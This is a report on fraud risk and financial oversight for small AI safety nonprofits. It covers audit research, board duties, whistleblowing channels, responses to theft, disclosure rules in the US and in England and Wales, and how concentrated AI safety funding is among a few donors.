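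Cai and Choi (2019), in *Regulatory Thresholds and Compliance with Audit Requirements*, found the same behavior across many states in tax returns from 1989 to 2015. It was stronger where the state based its threshold on total revenue instead of contributions, and at lower thresholds. It also varied with characteristics associated with misreporting financial information.

This last result is a problem for studies like Duguay's. If badly run charities are more likely to stay just below the threshold, the charities just above it will look better governed even if audits do nothing. Cai and Choi try to avoid this by dropping the charities closest to the threshold, where most of the sorting happens, and comparing those a little further away. The groups then differ more in size, so the comparison is less exact. St.Clair's estimates suggest that only a small share of charities move, so sorting seems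 unlikely to explain all of Duguay's findings, but it could exaggerate them.

Evidence from California is less encouraging. A 2004 state law requires larger charities to have audited accounts and an audit committee, as Neely describes in *Governance Legislation in the Nonprofit Sector*. According to St.Clair, Neely found in a 2011 study that the law had little effect on the quality of charities' financial reports and mainly increased their accounting fees. Duguay and Neely measured different things, so both could be right. An audit may lead a charity to adopt better policies without noticeably improving its accounts.

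### Audits of American cities and Indonesian roads

Two studies of governments give opposite impressions of how well audits work. *Government Audits* (Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, 2023) examines the federal Single Audit, which American cities must have if their federal funding exceeds a threshold. The city hires an outside firm to check its spending, much as a nonprofit would. This paper too uses a regression discontinuity, adjusted for repeated audits and delayed effects. Crossing the threshold made an audit 20% more likely, and cities didn't seem to manipulate their funding to avoid one.

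The extra audits had no measurable effect on the cities' revenues, taxes or administrative spending. The estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Cuneo and colleagues suggest that the federal government could raise the threshold.

Olken's experiment in Indonesia, published in 2007, found that the certainty of a government audit reduced the share of road spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Olken studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money, randomly chose some of them, and raised their chance of an audit to 100%. To measure theft, he had engineers estimate what each road should have cost and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. But Cuneo and colleagues point out that around 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. They suggest that officials expected to escape punishment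 even if an auditor caught them.

Of these studies, Olken's gives the most convincing evidence that audits reduce theft, because it used random assignment, but its setting is the least like a research nonprofit in Berkeley or London.

### Why do the results differ?

Cuneo and colleagues offer an explanation. In their model, a government should pay for an audit only if

chance of abuse × chance of successful enforcement × amount recovered > cost of the audit

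Audits should be most useful where government is neither weak nor strong. Under a weak government, abuse is common but nobody punishes it, so an audit achieves little, and under a strong one there is less abuse to find. A review of earlier studies found that most of the successes came from places like Brazil, Puerto Rico and Indonesia. However, there were few studies from very rich or very poor countries, and researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

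Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out deterrence. They use it to assess whether one more audit is worthwhile, assuming officials' behavior stays the same. They warn that abolishing all audits could encourage abuse.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Olken measured missing money directly, while the study of cities used broad financial totals. If a clerk in a city with a $50 million budget stole $100,000, the theft would be 0.2% of the budget, too little to notice in the total. So audits could have reduced theft in American cities without noticeably changing those totals.

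Like an American city, a small nonprofit operates under courts and police that can punish a thief. But like an Indonesian village, it may have no finance department, and an auditor may be the first outsider to ask for its invoices. An audit therefore has more to improve there than at a city with a full-time treasurer, which fits Duguay's results. A first audit at such a nonprofit plausibly deters some theft, but nobody has shown this directly. The closest evidence is Harris and colleagues' finding that audited charities disclosed fewer diversions.

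### Does it matter that the client pays the auditor?

An auditor who gives a client bad news risks losing that client. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu studied this risk using more than 570,000 Single Audit reports on organizations that spend federal money, including nonprofits and universities. When the government raised the audit threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, some auditors stood to lose clients that no longer needed them. The researchers followed those auditors' other clients, whose rules had not changed.

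Before the change, about 7% of the opinions in the sample were negative. The rate then fell by about three percentage points at auditors exposed to the change, compared with similar auditors who weren't exposed. The result also held among clients that had been above the new threshold all along, which makes it less likely that clients had become more honest. Hajda and colleagues think it more likely that the auditors became lenient to keep their remaining business. Clients that received a negative opinion were also about two percentage points more likely to switch auditors the next year.

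Those opinions partly concern compliance with federal rules, so the numbers may not apply to an ordinary audit of a research group. But the incentive is the same, and it is strongest when the person whose work is being audited chooses the auditor. A donor also learns only a little from a clean opinion, because nearly 88% of the opinions in the full dataset were fully positive.

### When does the law require an audit?

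The rules depend on where an organization raises money as well as where it is based. A charity registered to solicit donations in New York must file an audit if its gross revenue and support exceed $1 million, according to *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop*, a presentation by an assistant attorney general (Sugarman, 2026). Independent board members must oversee the audit. If revenue and support are between $250,000 and $1 million, a review by an independent accountant is enough, according to the Dyson Foundation.

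| Jurisdiction | Threshold for an audit | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New York | More than $1 million in revenue and support | Accountant's review above $250,000, unaudited report below that |
| California | $2 million in gross revenue, not counting some government funding | No audit under the 2004 law |
| England and Wales | £1 million in income for many years, with a government plan to raise it to £1.5 million | A lighter "independent examination", except for the smallest charities |
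| US federal funding | $1 million of federal money spent in a year | No Single Audit |

A charity in England or Wales with an income between £1 million and £1.5 million may need an audit, depending on which income threshold applies to its financial year. A charity with a lower income may also need one if it holds large assets.

A California research group with $1.5 million in revenue falls below California's audit threshold, but it may still need an audit if it asks New Yorkers for money, because New York requires organizations that solicit contributions there to register. The five-person nonprofit from earlier sections, with receipts of $1 million, would be right at New York's threshold, so one unexpected donation could mean it has to pay for an audit.

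### Is an audit worth the cost as protection against fraud?

An audit is hard to justify by fraud alone. Suppose it costs $20,000 and would reduce a $100,000 theft by a third, which treats ACFE's 33% association as if it were an effect. The audit then saves about $33,000 in a year when there is a theft, and nothing in other years. To break even, the yearly risk of a theft would have to be

$20,000 ÷ $33,333 = 60%

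This leaves out thefts that the audit prevents. The table adds a case more favorable to the audit, in which the audit also prevents 30% of thefts, roughly in line with Harris and colleagues' result. The table also shows the effect of a smaller theft ($69,000, the nonprofit median) and of a cheaper audit.

| Assumed benefit of the audit | Break-even yearly risk, $20,000 audit | Break-even yearly risk, $8,000 audit |
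|---|---|---|
| Cuts a $69,000 loss by a third | 87% | 35% |
| Cuts a $100,000 loss by a third | 60% | 24% |
| Prevents 30% of thefts and cuts the rest from $100,000 by a third | 38% | 15% |

Even the most favorable figure in the table is higher than the earlier estimates of how often charities suffer insider fraud, which ranged from about 0.1% to 13% a year. At a risk of 1% a year and under the generous assumptions, a $20,000 audit would pay for itself only if the typical theft were about $3.75 million, which is more than many small groups spend in a year.

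Real prices are hard to find. St.Clair quotes one firm in the New York area that charged $8,000 to $20,000 for a nonprofit audit and $4,500 or more for a review. Those prices are at least ten years old, so $20,000 seems a reasonable guess for a small organization's audit now, though a simple one may pay less. Prices also depend on demand from other organizations. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised public companies' demand for auditors, nonprofits' audit fees rose more than twice as fast as before, according to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*.

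An audit may add less to a nonprofit's costs than its full fee. The New York firm's audit fee included preparing Form 990, for which it otherwise charged at least $2,500. If a nonprofit would have paid for that anyway, an $8,000 audit adds $5,500 to its costs, and the break-even risk in the generous case falls to about 10%. But the fee doesn't include the time staff spend finding documents and answering questions.

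A treasurer who reads the bank statement every month would probably catch the fake contractor sooner than an audit would, at a fraction of the cost. A small nonprofit can't spread a large loss over many years, so it may reasonably pay more for insurance than it expects to get back. That reasoning applies less well to an audit, which doesn't pay out after a loss and may miss the theft altogether.

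### Other reasons to have an audit

The law requires many organizations to have an audit. Organizations below the legal thresholds probably have one most often because somebody asks for it. Major donors, lenders and charity evaluators often expect audited accounts, according to Wiss' *Nonprofit Audit Requirements*. Wiss is an accounting firm that sells audits, but its claim fits St.Clair's observation that many larger nonprofits have audits because of their grants. Audit requirements may also affect which charities donors choose, as Duguay (2018) argues in *The Economic Consequences of Financial Audit Regulation in the Charitable Sector*.

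An audit also catches honest mistakes, which are probably more common than theft. A research group might spend a grant for interpretability work on general salaries because nobody tracked the restriction, and then have to repay it. Preparing for an audit also helps, because an organization can't pass one without reconciled accounts and a file of contracts. A group that expects to need an audit in two years can start keeping those records now, which will make the first audit cheaper and any theft easier to see.

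### Cheaper checks

A review costs less than an audit but offers little protection against theft. St.Clair notes that the accountant doesn't test enough to assess the risk of fraud or fully understand the organization's controls. A review would very likely miss the fictitious contractor, because total spending on contractors would look normal.

A better choice against theft is an engagement that accountants call **agreed-upon procedures**. The nonprofit chooses specific checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The treasurer of a small research group could ask an accountant to:

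- get a year of bank statements directly from the bank and list everyone who received money
- compare vendors' addresses and bank details with those of employees
- match every payroll payment to a signed contract
- ask a researcher, without the operations manager present, whether each new contractor did the work

This list has no materiality threshold, so a $1,500 payment gets the same attention as a $50,000 one. The price depends on the number of checks. The main risk is that the list omits the checks that would catch the theft, so the operations manager shouldn't write it. The report also won't satisfy a law or funder that requires an audit.

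Surprise checks cost even less, because a board member can do them. The treasurer, for example, can pick one month at random, without warning, and check every payment in it. At 600 payments a year, that is about 50 payments, only slightly more than the 40 in the auditor's sample. If someone steals every month, those 50 will include a false payment, whereas the auditor's sample had a 43% chance of missing all 12. The treasurer can then ask a colleague about each unfamiliar payee instead of relying on the invoice.

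The surprise check is much less likely to catch a thief who steals only once. A single false payment has a one-in-twelve chance of falling in the month the treasurer picks, and about a one-in-fifteen chance of landing in the auditor's random sample. If the payment is large, the auditor is more likely than the treasurer to find it, because auditors also select large payments from the whole year to check. The treasurer can do the same by asking the bank for a list of the year's 20 largest payments.

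## What must the board do that staff cannot?

The board has to check the executive director, because staff cannot safely do it. The director sets their pay, can dismiss them, and can often persuade one of them to release a payment. The board also has to hear complaints about the director and take charge when money goes missing. The evidence below again comes from organizations outside AI safety.

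### How costly is fraud by executives?

Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for other employees. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months, almost three times as long as employees' frauds. Multiplying the number of cases at each level by the average loss suggests that owners and executives took about 44% of the money.

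These figures probably overstate the danger at a small nonprofit, because they combine executives with business owners and include very large companies. The five-person nonprofit from earlier sections, with $400,000 in assets, would run out of money before it lost $475,000. But its director could still take more than anyone else there, and hide it for longer.

Examiners named a poor "tone at the top", meaning the example that leaders set, as the main cause of 20% of frauds by owners and executives, compared with 7% of frauds overall. Victim organizations imposed no punishment in 12% of cases involving owners and executives, compared with 2% of those involving employees, although some of the unpunished were presumably owners with nobody above them to discipline them.

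### Two prosecutions in California

Two California cases from 2026 show how prosecutors think a chief executive can steal without the board noticing. Neither seems to have reached a verdict, so the accounts below are allegations.

San Francisco prosecutors charged the former chief executive of the United Council for Human Services, a charity for homeless people, with nine felonies. They allege that she had "near-exclusive financial control" and paid herself public money between 2019 and 2023, partly through undocumented cash withdrawals. They accuse her of stealing $91,000 and misappropriating more than $1.2 million (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, *Former Nonprofit CEO Charged with Stealing and Misappropriating Public Funds*, 2026). News reports, such as Fortune's *Former San Francisco homeless charity CEO stole $1.2 million in public funds* (2026), tend to call the whole $1.2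 million stolen.

The board could not judge the state of the charity's bank account from her good public reputation. She had led the charity for nearly two decades before it dismissed her in 2023. In November 2021, during the period of the alleged thefts, the mayor gave her an award for her service, according to Newsday.

The other case concerns The Painted Turtle, a camp for seriously ill children. In *CEO Charged With Embezzling Over $5M From The Painted Turtle Camp* (2026), the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced 15 felony counts against the camp's former chief executive, who allegedly took $5.2 million between 2018 and 2025. That is roughly $700,000 a year, or about 9% of what the camp spent in 2023. *49-year-old former CEO of camp for sick kids charged with embezzling* (Boone, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of changing or deleting computer records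 to hide the thefts.

According to the complaint, the camp's former CEO had also been acting as its controller, the person in charge of its accounting. The NonProfit Times' *Ex-CEO At Newman Founded Camp Charged* (2026) reports that the camp hired a separate controller in July 2025 and that she found irregularities in August. If the allegations are true, the new controller noticed within about two months what the board had missed for seven years. A board that can't afford a controller could get some of that benefit by hiring an outside accountant to go through the books for a few days.

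An Arkansas nonprofit's former director received four years in prison for a $1.7 million fraud (McClallen, 2026, *Former Arkansas Nonprofit Director Sentenced for $1.7 Million Fraud Scheme*).

### What should the treasurer check?

Larger boards often give financial oversight to a finance committee, a few directors who meet between board meetings. On a small board, the treasurer can do most of this work. The table assumes that the treasurer can't make payments.

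| When | Task | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Get bank and card statements directly from the bank and read them | Cash withdrawals, payments to the director, unfamiliar payees |
| Every month | Approve the director's expenses and card purchases, with receipts | Personal spending |
| Every quarter | Compare spending with the budget and ask about large differences | False bills, or an honest shortage of money |
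| Every year | Ask directors and senior staff to list their outside interests, and compare the lists with the payees | Contracts with relatives or friends |
| Every year | Compare the director's actual pay with the amount the board approved | Unauthorized raises and bonuses |
| Every year | Ask the bank for all accounts, cards and users in the organization's name | Forgotten users and hidden accounts |
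| Every year | Talk to the auditor without the director | Missing documents or pressure on staff |

Investigators said the president of L-Town Charities, in North Carolina, used its bank card for more than $400,000 of online gambling and unauthorized purchases over two years, according to WSOC TV's *Former nonprofit president pleads guilty in embezzlement case* (2026). That averages about $17,000 a month. A treasurer who read the card statements would have needed little accounting skill to question the spending.

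A board member has to approve the director's expenses because an employee can't easily refuse their boss. The treasurer should see each receipt, not just the card total, along with the names of the guests at a dinner and the reason for a trip.

The outside interests matter because executives often steal through other people. Corruption occurred in 66% of ACFE's cases from executive and upper management departments, compared with 45% of all cases. A related-party transaction is a deal between the organization and an insider, or an insider's relative or business. Such a deal can be legitimate, for example if a director's spouse rents the group an office below the market price. But the other board members should decide on the deal without the director, get a competing quote, and record their reasons in the minutes.

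The pay check takes a few minutes. If the board approved a salary of $150,000, the payroll report should show $12,500 a month.

The auditor's letter to the board is useful, but the director will probably read it too. The nonprofit Saprea published one (2026) that names both the board and management as its intended readers. The auditor attached a list of corrections to the accounts and a copy of management's written statements to the auditor. In a private conversation with the auditor, the treasurer can ask who made the entries that needed correcting and whether anyone was slow to produce documents.

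Oversight takes time that directors could spend raising money or advising on research. Peppiatt argues in *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* that the best amount of oversight is therefore less than the maximum. He also doubts that general rules help much. A board that has to meet five times a year instead of four may spread the same oversight over five meetings. He proposes building oversight into the board's schedule instead of leaving directors to do it in their own time. A small board could start each meeting by looking through the latest bank statement together.

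### What can a board of three do?

A board of three needs to give each financial task to a particular person, though it doesn't need a finance committee. Suppose the board consists of the executive director, a treasurer and a chair. The treasurer reads the financial statements and compares spending with the budget, while the chair approves the director's expenses. The treasurer and chair set the director's pay without the director in the room, and they talk alone for ten minutes at the end of every meeting.

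If the chair is a close friend of the director, the two can outvote a treasurer who wants to investigate. The board can agree in advance that any member may, without a vote, see the bank records, speak to the outside accountant, and spend up to a fixed amount, say $5,000, on a lawyer. The director is much more likely to accept this rule while nobody is under suspicion.

The chair should also read the statements in place of the treasurer a few times a year. The treasurer of a Michigan music booster club took tens of thousands of dollars over about a decade, possibly only a few hundred dollars a month, according to The Daily News' *Former Kingsford Music Booster Club treasurer sentenced for embezzlement* (2026). In ACFE's survey, the main offender was a board member in just 30 cases, but the median loss in those cases was $316,000.

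The same person should never be both president and treasurer. A man who held both posts at a Michigan youth baseball league pleaded guilty to embezzling from it, according to the Daily Press article *Former Soo Area Little League president sentenced for embezzling* (2026).

### Can the director's friends provide oversight?

Friends can provide some oversight, but they shouldn't be the only people who check the director's own spending. According to an article Peppiatt cites, boards fail to challenge executives because they have too little time and information, are unfamiliar with how nonprofits work, and want to avoid conflict. A fixed routine helps with time and information. It also makes conflict less likely, because a treasurer who suddenly asks a friend for a single receipt may seem to be accusing them, which a monthly request for receipts avoids.

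Barring the director's friends from the board might leave a small AI safety organization with no board, so it makes more sense to give each member tasks that their conflicts of interest don't affect. A friend of the director can advise on research and hiring, but someone else should approve the director's expenses and lead any investigation. An employee who sits on the board depends on the director for their job, so they shouldn't do either. A funder has good reason to care where the money went, but a grantmaker who recommended the grant may be embarrassed to find that someone stole it.

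The evidence that board independence prevents theft is weak. Harris and colleagues found no separate link between independent board members and diversions. Peppiatt also cites a study in which strong executives were associated with more giving by board members, but not with lower attendance or less participation in oversight, so a forceful executive doesn't necessarily have a passive board.

Formal independence may also be a poor predictor of what someone would do in a crisis. The board could learn more by asking a prospective treasurer whether they would be willing to call the bank tonight and suspend the director's access. Someone who hesitates because they share a house with the director is the wrong choice. An accountant who has never met the director may be a better choice, even if they know nothing about AI.

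The law puts only modest pressure on boards to do this work. In New York, courts generally don't second-guess a board that followed a reasonable process, and Peppiatt notes that usually only the attorney general can sue over a breach of duty. Perlman (2014) writes in *When Funds Go Missing, What Can You Do?* that directors generally aren't liable for stolen money unless they were grossly negligent. But he recalls a state lawyer who argued that an unpaid treasurer should have found a fraud much sooner, and the city of Fresno is suing the board members of its arts council.

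### How can eight people report a colleague?

Staff need a way to report the director to someone outside the office. Tips from employees exposed nearly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's survey (43% were found through tips, and 55% of those tips came from employees). When people reported informally, they most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%), who at an eight-person nonprofit is probably the director.

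In such a small group, colleagues recognize each other's writing, and the facts in a complaint can also identify who wrote it. If only the operations manager and one researcher saw an invoice, a director who reads a complaint about it knows that one of them probably wrote it. Only 14% of the tips in ACFE's survey were anonymous, although few of those organizations were this small. Keeping a complaint from the person it concerns is more realistic than hiding the writer's identity from everyone.

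A workable arrangement for eight people might look like this:

- Staff can report to either of two people, such as the treasurer and an outside lawyer, in case one of them is close to the suspect.
- They report by phone or in person, using their own phones, because whoever administers the work accounts may be able to read messages there.
- The recipient writes a short note in their own words and leaves out how the person found out.
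- Someone who won't give a name can use a web form that asks only for the payee, date, amount and type of problem, with no space for prose.

If someone reports a suspicious payment, the treasurer can conceal the tip by asking for the paperwork on ten payments, including that one. This works only if the treasurer makes similar requests in ordinary months. The treasurer can also call each staff member twice a year to ask whether they have any concerns about the money, so that talking to the treasurer doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

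Protecting staff from retaliation has the same difficulty. A rule that the director can't dismiss anyone who has made a report would require telling the director who made one. Instead, the board can require its approval before the director dismisses *anyone*.

Contractors and vendors should have the treasurer's contact details too, since they may see things that staff can't, such as a request to send a payment back to the director. A mistaken report can harm an innocent person, so the treasurer should treat any report as a reason to check documents, not as proof.

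### What happens after someone suspects a theft?

Suppose the treasurer finds three payments to a company registered at the director's home address. The payments may have an innocent explanation, but the treasurer and chair should secure the money and the records before they ask the director to explain.

If the director is suspected of fraud, board members download statements directly from the bank, copy the accounting records and the log of changes, and preserve the director's work email. They then suspend the director's access to the bank, cards, payroll and any cryptocurrency. A bank may refuse instructions from a board member who has no authority over the account, so the board should beforehand give the chair or treasurer the power to suspend users, but not to make payments.

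Perlman also recommends limiting access before the confrontation, and suggests delaying the confrontation if the suspect might destroy evidence. But the organization can lose more money during the delay if the suspect can still spend. The typical fraud by an owner or executive in ACFE's survey cost $20,700 a month, or almost $5,000 a week.

The board's next call is to a lawyer who doesn't depend on the director for work. The lawyer can advise on whether to put the director on paid or unpaid leave, how to keep the investigation confidential, and what to tell staff. Legal advice also matters before anyone discusses repayment, because in some places it can be a crime to threaten to call the police unless a suspect pays.

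The board should contact its insurer before it spends much on an investigation or agrees to a settlement. Crime insurance, also called fidelity or employee dishonesty coverage, reimburses theft by staff up to a limit, after the organization bears an initial amount called the deductible. Policies vary, but these conditions are common:

- The organization must notify the insurer promptly and submit detailed proof of the loss by a deadline, often a few months later.
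- Coverage for an employee ends once the organization learns that they have stolen, so a thief who gets a second chance may be uninsured.
- Unpaid directors, volunteers and outside bookkeepers may not count as employees unless the policy adds them.
- The organization must not give up the insurer's right to recover money from the thief, which a private settlement could do.

With a $100,000 limit and a $5,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $64,000 of a $69,000 theft but only $100,000 of a $250,000 one. Victims told an insurer about the fraud in only 7% of ACFE's cases. Many presumably had no suitable policy, but some may have missed a payout they were entitled to.

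The investigation has to establish how much is missing and who took it. Perlman suggests that the treasurer, the lawyer, and a forensic accountant or auditor do this together. A small group can start more cheaply by listing every payment to the suspicious company and then every payment the director benefited from. The list should go back to the start of the director's tenure, because first estimates are often far too low. The board should then give the director a chance to explain. If the company is a spouse's catering business that fed three real workshops, the board has found an undisclosed conflict of interest, but perhaps not a theft.

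### Police, regulators and donors

Perlman advises investigating before calling the police, because an early report could accuse an innocent employee. Once the evidence is solid, reporting often leads to a successful prosecution. Among the ACFE cases that victims referred to law enforcement, 72% ended in a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, prosecutors declined 14%, and 2% ended in an acquittal at trial. The high success rate may partly reflect which cases victims chose to refer. Perlman also warns that the police may decline a case because the amount is small or the evidence is difficult.

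Referrals to law enforcement have become less common, falling from 69% of cases in ACFE's 2008 edition to 54% in 2026. The most common reason for not referring a case was that internal discipline seemed sufficient (51%), and 20% cited a private settlement. Perlman says that some nonprofits have quietly recovered their money and avoided bad publicity. This can benefit the nonprofit, but it leaves the thief with a clean record when applying for a job at another charity.

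A small nonprofit may not be able to keep the theft secret anyway. The five-person nonprofit would have to disclose a theft of more than $20,000 on Form 990, even if the thief repaid it or, as Associations Now (2014) notes, an insurer covered it. The rules in England and Wales are stricter about the timing of disclosure.

| | US federal return (Form 990) | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| What the organization must report | Diversions above the limit | Thefts that are serious for that charity, with no minimum amount |
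| When | In the return for the year of discovery | As soon as trustees know of an actual or suspected incident |
| Who receives it | The IRS and the public | The Charity Commission |
| Does the guidance require a police report? | No | Yes, for fraud |

A US nonprofit may not have to disclose a theft on Form 990 until more than a year after discovering it. If it discovers the theft in January 2026 and its financial year ends in December, the form is due in May 2027, or November 2027 with an extension. State regulators, government funders and grant agreements may require an earlier report.

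British trustees can't wait that long. The Charity Commission's *How to report a serious incident in your charity* (2019) calls for "prompt, full and frank disclosure", even if the charity has already told the police or its donors. The Commission's *Compliance Toolkit* says that charities must report fraud to the police. The Commission's examples set no minimum loss, so trustees have to judge a theft against the charity's income and the risk of further harm. A £5,000 theft would probably be serious for a charity with an annual income of £100,000, but may not be for one with £50 million. The law firm HCR Law advises trustees who decide not to report to keep a clear record of the decision, since they may have to justify it later.

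Donors should hear about a theft from the organization before they read about it elsewhere. The Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *A big story awaits you in the IRS Form 990* (2020) tells reporters that the form's question about diversions is the one line that immediately signals a good story. The Tax Adviser reports that answers to this question have also prompted IRS inquiries. A short letter to donors can give the amount, say whether the theft affected restricted grants, and explain which checks have changed. The lawyer should read the letter first, because it may affect a prosecution or name someone who turns out to be innocent.

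### How much of the money comes back?

Most victims recover little or nothing. In ACFE's survey, 56% recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss, and 15% recovered all of it. If the partial recoveries averaged half the loss (an assumption), the average victim got back

15% + 29% × 50% ≈ 30%

of what it lost. For a $69,000 theft, that would be about $20,000, possibly less after legal costs.

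Victims sued in only 25% of cases, although 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. Collecting the money is harder than winning if the thief has already spent it, so Perlman suggests finding out what the thief owns before suing. He accepts that a board may reasonably decide not to sue if the case would cost more than it could recover, and mentions a repayment plan as an alternative. Repaying $69,000 at $500 a month would take eleven and a half years.

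## How does reliance on a few donors change the risk?

A donor who supplies most of a nonprofit's income has a strong reason to check how it spends the money, but the nonprofit also has a strong reason to hide a theft from that donor. Which effect matters more depends on whether the donor looks at the accounts, and the largest AI safety funder asks most American charities for very few financial records. Relying on one donor also leaves a nonprofit exposed if the donor, rather than its own staff, is committing fraud.

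### How concentrated is AI safety funding?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about 72% of the AI safety money that major funders donated in 2025. That share comes from adding up the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders published by Manifund, a platform where people propose projects to donors. The table shows the estimates as of November 2026.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
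|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient's share falls to about 54% in 2026, and the true figure is probably lower because its $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The other rows are also rough estimates. For example, SFF's total includes other causes, although 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another.

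Funding for the field is less diverse than the number of funders suggests, because the same people finance several of them. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplied the other $34 million. Both men are also backing the first round of a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. A research group with grants from all three funders may therefore depend mostly on Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn.

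Some groups have a broader range of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences. But a single grant can still be very large. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, more than eight times Coefficient's next-largest grant to the group that year.

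Staff at AI companies could become a major new source of donations. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and about half of its employees are in a program for donating their stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion more in matching donations from the company. It isn't clear how much will go to AI safety, but 1% of the employees' pledges would be $230 million, more than half of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

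The money may take a while to arrive because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some have put shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. Hundreds of new donors would also be less independent of one another than they look, since their wealth depends on the same share price, which fell 8.5% on the second day of trading.

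### Who has a reason to check?

The larger a donor's share of the nonprofit's income, the more reason it has to pay for a check against fraud. Suppose a check costs $3,000 and would save the nonprofit $5,000 on average. A donor who supplies 70% of the income has a $3,500 share of that saving, so the check is worth paying for. If ten donors supply 10% each, each donor's share is only $500, so none has a reason to pay for the check alone, even though the group would gain $2,000 from it.

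A large donor can also insist on answers about the organization's finances. A director can ignore a $500 donor who asks to see the bank statements, but can't easily refuse the funder who pays most of the salaries.

Having several large donors may be worse than having one if each assumes that another has checked. Suppose a sole funder would examine the accounts half the time. Three funders acting independently would do about as well if each had a 21% chance of examining them:

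1 − (1 − 0.21)^3 ≈ 51%

If three donors relied on one another so much that each one's chance of checking a group's finances fell to 10%, the chance that any of them checked would be only 27%. These numbers are invented, but it is easy to assume wrongly that another donor has checked. A new donor may treat a grant from Coefficient as proof that somebody has examined the group's finances, when it may mainly mean that Coefficient liked the research.

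Large, infrequent payments also make a theft easier to overlook. Suppose the five-person nonprofit from earlier sections receives its whole $1 million budget each January, has no reserves, and loses $3,000 a month to a fictitious contractor. It wouldn't run short until mid-December. If it received $250,000 each quarter instead, it would run short in the last days of March, after losing $9,000. Real spending never matches a budget this closely, and reserves would delay the warning, but a large bank balance gives people less reason to ask where the money went.

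### What if the main funder stops paying?

Suppose one funder supplies 70% of this nonprofit's $1 million income in monthly payments. An insider steals $69,000, the median nonprofit loss, and the funder pauses its payments when the board reports the theft. The nonprofit had $400,000 in assets, so it has $331,000 left. It spends about $83,300 a month and still receives $25,000 a month from other donors. If all its assets are cash, it can continue for

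$331,000 ÷ ($83,300 − $25,000) ≈ 5.7 months

If the other donors also pause, the money lasts four months. A three-month pause by the main funder alone would use up $175,000 of reserves, about two and a half times what the thief took. The funder might make up the missed payments later, but by then a researcher may have taken another job.

The funder might also never resume payment. If reporting the theft raises the chance of losing the funder by ten percentage points, the expected first-year cost is $70,000, slightly more than the theft. A director who makes this calculation may be tempted to dismiss the thief quietly.

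Replacing the main funder with seven donors of $100,000 each would make a disaster less likely, but it wouldn't change the expected cost if each donor were as likely to leave as the main funder. With a 10% chance of losing each donor independently, the nonprofit would lose at most one of them 85% of the time. Donors in a field this small talk to each other, though, so several might leave together.

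It's hard to predict how a major AI safety funder would react to a theft. Petrovits and colleagues found that donors gave less to charities that had disclosed weak controls. However, contributions to the Singularity Institute rose in the year after its theft. Professional funders that supply most of a group's income might behave differently from both sets of donors.

Funders sometimes leave suddenly for reasons unrelated to theft. Manifund reports that in October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant three days after announcing its recommendations, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, lost two of its three largest funders. One collapsed, and the other, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

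In the fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure attributed the foundation's decision largely to concerns about reputation, not doubts about the group's work. This is the grantee's own account. The group's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, and it had about $200,000 in the bank, enough for less than a month. A funder that worries about its reputation might well also pause payments after a theft.

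### What do the funders require?

Coefficient Giving examines a project carefully before funding it but asks for few financial records. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. Most questions concern the planned work, its likely impact and how much money it needs. The table combines that description with guidance from Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*.

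| Subject | What Coefficient asks of a US charity |
|---|---|
| Due diligence | Normally only active charity status in the IRS database |
| Budget | A detailed budget, for which it offers a template, speeds up payment |
| Indirect costs, such as administration | Usually no more than 15% of direct costs |
| Reports | No formal written reports by default |
| Check-ins | Commonly every six months, about the project's progress |
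| Unspent money | The charity returns it or asks for an extension, if the grant is restricted |
| Audit | The guidance mentions no requirement |

A charity with a thief on its staff would normally pass the IRS check. The rule on unspent money doesn't help much either, because a thief who records stolen money as research costs makes it look spent. However, Harris and colleagues did find a weak link between restricted donations and fewer diversions.

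Some of Coefficient's other safeguards are more useful. It pays only into a bank account in the grantee's legal name, which makes it harder for a director to send the grant to a personal account. It also has a confidential reporting service, run by an independent organization, for concerns about its own staff or its grantees. An employee of a five-person group could use the service to report the director to someone outside the office.

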